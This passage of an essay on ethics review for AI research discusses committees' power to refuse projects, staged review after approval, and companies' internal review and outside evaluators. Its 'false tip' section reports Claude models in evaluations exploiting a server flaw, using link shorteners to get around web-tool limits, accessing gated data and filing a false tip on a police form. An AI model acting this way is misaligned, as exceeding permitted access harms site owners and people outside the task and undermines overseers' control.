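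Asking researchers about risks earlier doesn't guarantee useful answers. Prunkl and colleagues describe a trial in which a British funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, asked nanoscience applicants to list their projects' risks, including those to society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety rather than future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they felt "out of their depth". Those who looked further ahead had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This fits Stanford's experience that a mixed panel can see risks that researchers miss.

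Funders' forms can also discourage candour. Prunkl and colleagues point out that most forms ask about public benefit, so applicants gain little by mentioning harm. The Stanford scholars proposed that the National Science Foundation, which already requires a statement of "broader impacts", should ask about harm in the same place. They suggested it could also add a reviewer or two to assess the answers.

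There is little evidence that recommendations 1 and 7 have changed what funders do. The ESR and the NeurIPS statements began before the Ada Lovelace Institute published the recommendations. Before the report came out, when UKRI still expected publication in June 2022, it announced that the Arts and Humanities Research Council had taken up the recommendations. It did not specify which ones it meant or how the council's Responsible AI programme would apply them. The announcement is evidence of the council's interest, but it doesn't show that applicants to the programme have to write impact statements or that anyone assesses them.

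### Whether a committee may refuse

Participants in the 2021 workshops disagreed sharply over whether a committee should be able to reject a project because of its societal impact. Some thought that a research institution should not decide which research is appropriate on these grounds, and that researchers would come to see committees as policing problems that had not occurred. They wanted committees to require a statement about societal impact without judging its content. Others expected the statements to reveal some clear cases where the danger to society was too great, and wanted committees to consider this in their decisions.

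None of the Stanford researchers surveyed by Bernstein and colleagues disagreed more than slightly that the ESR should have the power to reject an especially problematic proposal. In the interviews, 11 of the 16 researchers supported such a power to some degree, though five of these stressed that the panel should first work with the researchers to improve the project. Engineers were more hesitant. One argued that a troubling technology may need more research because it is troubling. Another feared that funders would add a score for social good to the score for scientific merit. HAI's 2026 criteria move partly in that direction, since they list the ESR's recommendations beside intellectual merit.

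The ESR's founders respond to concerns about academic freedom by saying that researchers it turns down can look for money elsewhere. This works for one grant programme at one university, but it would work less well if most funders adopted similar reviews, as Bernstein and colleagues recognise. It doesn't work for an ethics committee, which can stop a project at its institution whoever is paying. A committee therefore needs stronger grounds for refusing a project than a funder does. It also needs a way to settle who decides what is good for society, and the workshops reached no agreement on this. The ESR's first panel was made up entirely of faculty, and its founders named the absence of community members as a limitation.

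Committees have good reason not to refuse theoretical work over harms they can't predict well, since they could imagine a harmful use for almost any improvement in machine learning. That reason is much weaker in the tattoo case, where the police are sponsoring the project and the applicants describe the intended use themselves. The 2018 studies that inferred sexual orientation and ethnicity from faces fall somewhere between the two, because the capability was clear from the start but its eventual users were not. A workable rule would let committees refuse a project if its stated use would cause serious harm that the researchers can't or won't reduce. In other cases, committees would ask for changes. American boards could not adopt even this rule for research under the Common Rule unless the clause on long-range effects were changed, which is why Stanford built its panel outside the board.

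The ESR's record provides little evidence of how often such a power would be used. At least one member of the first panel was interested in vetoing several projects, but the panel eventually supported all 41.

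## Review after approval and review inside companies

A committee that reviews a project before it starts can judge only the researchers' plan. In a clinical trial, the plan determines most of what will happen to participants, but in AI research many important facts don't exist yet. For example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that many popular face recognition systems performed much worse on women and on people with darker skin. A committee could have asked beforehand whether the training photographs covered everyone, but nobody could have measured the error rates before the systems were trained.

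Some projects have no fixed aim. Participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops compared them to a "fishing expedition", in which researchers explore a large dataset to see what turns up. A committee can't weigh the risks of a finding that the researchers haven't thought of. Publication brings further risks. A team that plans to release synthetic data, meaning artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones, has to generate the records before it can check whether they reveal anything about real people.

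Harm can also go unnoticed long after release. Researchers trained models on the MIT Tiny Images dataset, created in 2006, for more than a decade before the discovery of racist and sexist labels led to its removal, and copies may still be in use. Helena Sewell writes in *AI Ethics* that, at a panel on the report in January 2023, the computer scientist Wendy Hall asked whether anyone could have foreseen the ethical impacts of the World Wide Web when it was first suggested.

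### Four points of review

Oxford's committees already expect researchers to come back when they change a study. Recommendation 2 goes further by having committees look again at a risky project even if the plan hasn't changed. The Ada Lovelace Institute sets out four stages.

Every project would go through an initial screening at the design stage. The researchers could fill in a self-assessment like the UK Statistics Authority's, or consult the committee, which would either list the ethical issues it found or state that there were no substantial ones. The result would determine whether the project needs a committee review or an impact statement. The research institution would also check whether new funders and partners share its ethical commitments, which goes beyond the usual legal checks.

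The committee's main review would come at the development stage. Its thoroughness would depend on the level of risk, the researchers' training and whether a partner's committee has already reviewed the project. A specialist sub-committee could handle questions about data. The committee would also name a contact person for researchers whose aims or methods change during the project. Some workshop participants wanted each team to agree its own milestones with the committee, such as a grant application or the arrival of a new partner, and to have an interim review at each.

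Before publication, the researchers on a high-risk project would revisit their original assessment in light of the results and ask what had changed. Committee members would mainly advise. They could put the team in touch with someone who knows the field where the findings will be used, and help it decide whether to release the data and code. This is probably the most valuable of the added stages, since the team knows what it has built and can still choose not to release it.

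In the last check, two or three years after publication, a committee would take a group of projects that had needed significant review and find out who had cited them, how the press had received them and whether the expected benefits and harms had occurred. This would usually be too late to undo any damage, but it would teach committees which of their worries were justified, which they currently have almost no way of learning. Two or three years may be too short for some effects to appear, as Hall's question suggests, and citations are a poor guide to how a police force or an employer has used a piece of software.

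### The Alan Turing Institute's plan

The Ada Lovelace Institute's most detailed example is a plan by the Alan Turing Institute based on DevOps. In DevOps, the people who write a program and the people who run it work together throughout, releasing small changes and correcting them quickly. Under the plan, researchers would talk to the ethics committee while still defining a project, before applying for funding. They would update the project's documents as the work went on, and reviewers would comment in several quick rounds, for instance when the team gets access to open data, while it analyses the data and when it prepares to publish.

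The plan needs practising researchers who are willing to review, permanent specialist staff to keep the discussion going, and people with the authority to reject an application even when the project is already funded. The last of these may be the hardest to secure, because when a funded project is refused halfway through, the institution loses a grant and perhaps someone loses their job.

The changes were still in progress in 2022, so the report has no results from them, such as how many projects went through several rounds or whether a later round caught anything the first had missed. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls for research into how continuous review works in practice.

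### Workload, duplication and responsibility

The most obvious objection is the workload, and the reply is to reserve the later stages for high-risk work. As an invented example, suppose a committee receives 100 projects a year and its members spend four hours on each, or 400 hours in all. If a review before publication takes another four hours and the later check takes two, putting every project through all three stages would take 1,000 hours. Putting only ten high-risk projects through the later stages would bring the total to 460. The report's summary limits recommendation 2 to high-risk research, while the full text uses the word "particularly" for such research.

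A weakness of this reply is that someone has to decide which projects are high-risk at the design stage, when the least is known about them. A project that looks harmless on the form would never get the second review that might reveal its risks. Committees could reduce this danger by letting the contact person move a project into the high-risk group at any time, and by checking a few low-risk projects at random before publication.

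Duplication is also a risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute draws on a proposal for specialised committees by Agata Ferretti and colleagues, who warn that overlapping committees could make oversight confusing and inefficient. A team might get conflicting answers about its data from a sub-committee and the main committee.

Responsibility is harder to assign. The Institute wants committees to stop being the "owners" of ethical thinking and become "stewards" who guide researchers through it. Researchers may well be more open with an adviser than with an inspector, but a reviewer who has spent a year helping to shape a project will find it awkward to oppose its publication. If something goes wrong, the researchers can say that the committee was involved at every step. Informal advice is easy to ignore, as the Zurich experiment showed. A committee could avoid some of these problems by having one member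 advise the team and others make the formal decisions.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A recent case shows how harm can arise while research is under way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that the company's AI model, Claude, should not have taken on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

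According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and said that nobody had forwarded it to them.

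The Fortune article, an Associated Press story, does not mention whether this exercise had an ethics review. Even a university committee might well not have seen such a project, since nobody took part in it as a research subject.

The incident only partly supports later review. Anthropic says that in most of the cases it reported, Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task, and nobody reading a plan could have listed every restriction it would get around. The false tip seems different because the exercise called for performing tasks on real pages. A reviewer at the design stage could have asked what would happen if a random page contained a form for reporting a crime.

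A review before publication would have come too late to help once the exercise had begun. Someone had to read the records of what the model was doing. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Multi-stage review would therefore need a duty, not spelled out in the 2022 report, to stop and report when a system affects people outside the study.

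### How companies review their own research

Company staff who took part in the Ada Lovelace Institute's research described reviews that were in some ways ahead of the universities'. One company had a separate process for projects without human subjects, to assess their wider impact and whether they fitted the company's public commitments. Another company's committee might review a project when the team collected data, again before publication, and again afterwards to check whether the effects it had feared had occurred. This resembles recommendation 2, though the Institute couldn't tell whether other companies did the same. Companies can also afford full-time staff for this work.

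The committees drew members from across their companies, including engineering, research, legal and operations teams. None that the Institute heard from had a lay member or an outside expert. Some committees could only make recommendations, while others could halt a project or send it back to an earlier stage.

The Institute also found no corporate laboratory that had released its policies and criteria for ethics review. This is slightly too sweeping, because the Institute itself cites a law review article on Meta's process. According to the article, Meta considers what a study would add to public knowledge and its implications for society. Still, the article commits Meta to less than a published policy would.

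Google's review process shows what can go wrong when a company sets the criteria alone. From 2020, Google asked researchers working on "sensitive topics" to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams. The topics included face analysis and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. These are reasonable subjects for extra care, and the two 2018 studies of faces would have qualified. But in at least three reported cases, reviewers told researchers to "strike a more positive tone" or to remove references to Google products. The Institute adds that Google fired an AI ethics researcher after barring them from publishing a paper critical of large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

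Google was reviewing work shortly before publication, the stage at which recommendation 2 would have committees review research again. Another review does little for the public if the reviewers' job is to protect the company. Some university committee decisions also aim to spare the institution embarrassment, according to research the Institute cites, but a company may have a product to protect as well as its reputation.

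Public commitments offer some protection. After employees protested against a contract with the US Department of Defense, Google stated that it would not pursue AI for weapons. Workshop participants said that such "red lines" helped researchers understand what to worry about, but that it was hard to see how companies applied them. Companies can also easily withdraw these commitments, as Google did when it dropped the weapons pledge from its revised AI principles in February 2025. Because the pledge was public, people outside Google could see the change, which they would not have noticed in an unpublished rule.

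### The case for secrecy

Companies say competitors would learn what they are working on if they were open about their research. They also worry about sharing sensitive data, so they often ask outside experts to sign non-disclosure agreements. These agreements can last forever and carry heavy financial penalties, which may deter small charities and community groups.

Secrecy can also affect research participants. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, points out that companies may ask people to sign confidentiality agreements before they take part in studies of the newest language models. Even when an agreement lets participants report harm, its legal language may frighten them into keeping quiet. A committee then loses one of its best sources of information about problems during a study.

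The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that companies can be open about how they review research without describing each project. In Recommendation 5, it asks them to publish their criteria and procedures, and to report how many studies they approved, amended and rejected, and why. They could use invented cases as illustrations. They could also discuss a type of research with outsiders in general terms, then report what they changed as a result.

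This is a good answer for criteria and totals, but it works less well for outside committee members, who would need to see the actual proposals. The Institute's example of good practice avoids this difficulty because it involves only consultation. DeepMind wrote in 2022 that it had consulted more than 30 outside experts about the risks of its protein-folding research, which used AI to predict the shapes of proteins, and about how to release the results responsibly. The consultation was wide, but DeepMind remained free to disregard the advice.

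Researchers at Microsoft have also published a structured exercise to help their peers think through a project's effects on society, and McKee, at Google DeepMind, has published guidelines for studies with human participants. Such guidance helps researchers prepare for review, but outsiders can't learn from it how a company's own committee reaches its decisions.

### Outside evaluators

In late 2026 two AI companies gave outsiders much more access, though for a different purpose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic reasons, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute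 does, that outsiders should see the confidential material and publish their conclusions because the company can't publish everything itself. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations, each working within an agreed scope.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The tests of GPT-5 included deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. Anthropic publishes a report on each model it releases and a broader risk report every three to six months.

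All of this concerns what models can do and how safely a company handles them. The evaluators don't review research proposals, and their reports are no substitute for the criteria and figures called for in recommendation 5. An ethics committee would ask whether a planned study is fair to the people whose data it uses, or to the police officers who might receive a false tip. An evaluator could find no problems with a model without considering fairness to either group.

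The arrangements do show that companies can give outsiders access to confidential work on certain terms. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to their models. Anthropic can require METR to remove confidential information from its reports, and OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR did have the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. An outside member of a corporate ethics committee would need the same right.

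According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions so that its confidential information would not help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason to withhold details of how a company trains its models, but a much weaker reason to withhold the questions an ethics committee asks or the number of studies it has turned down.
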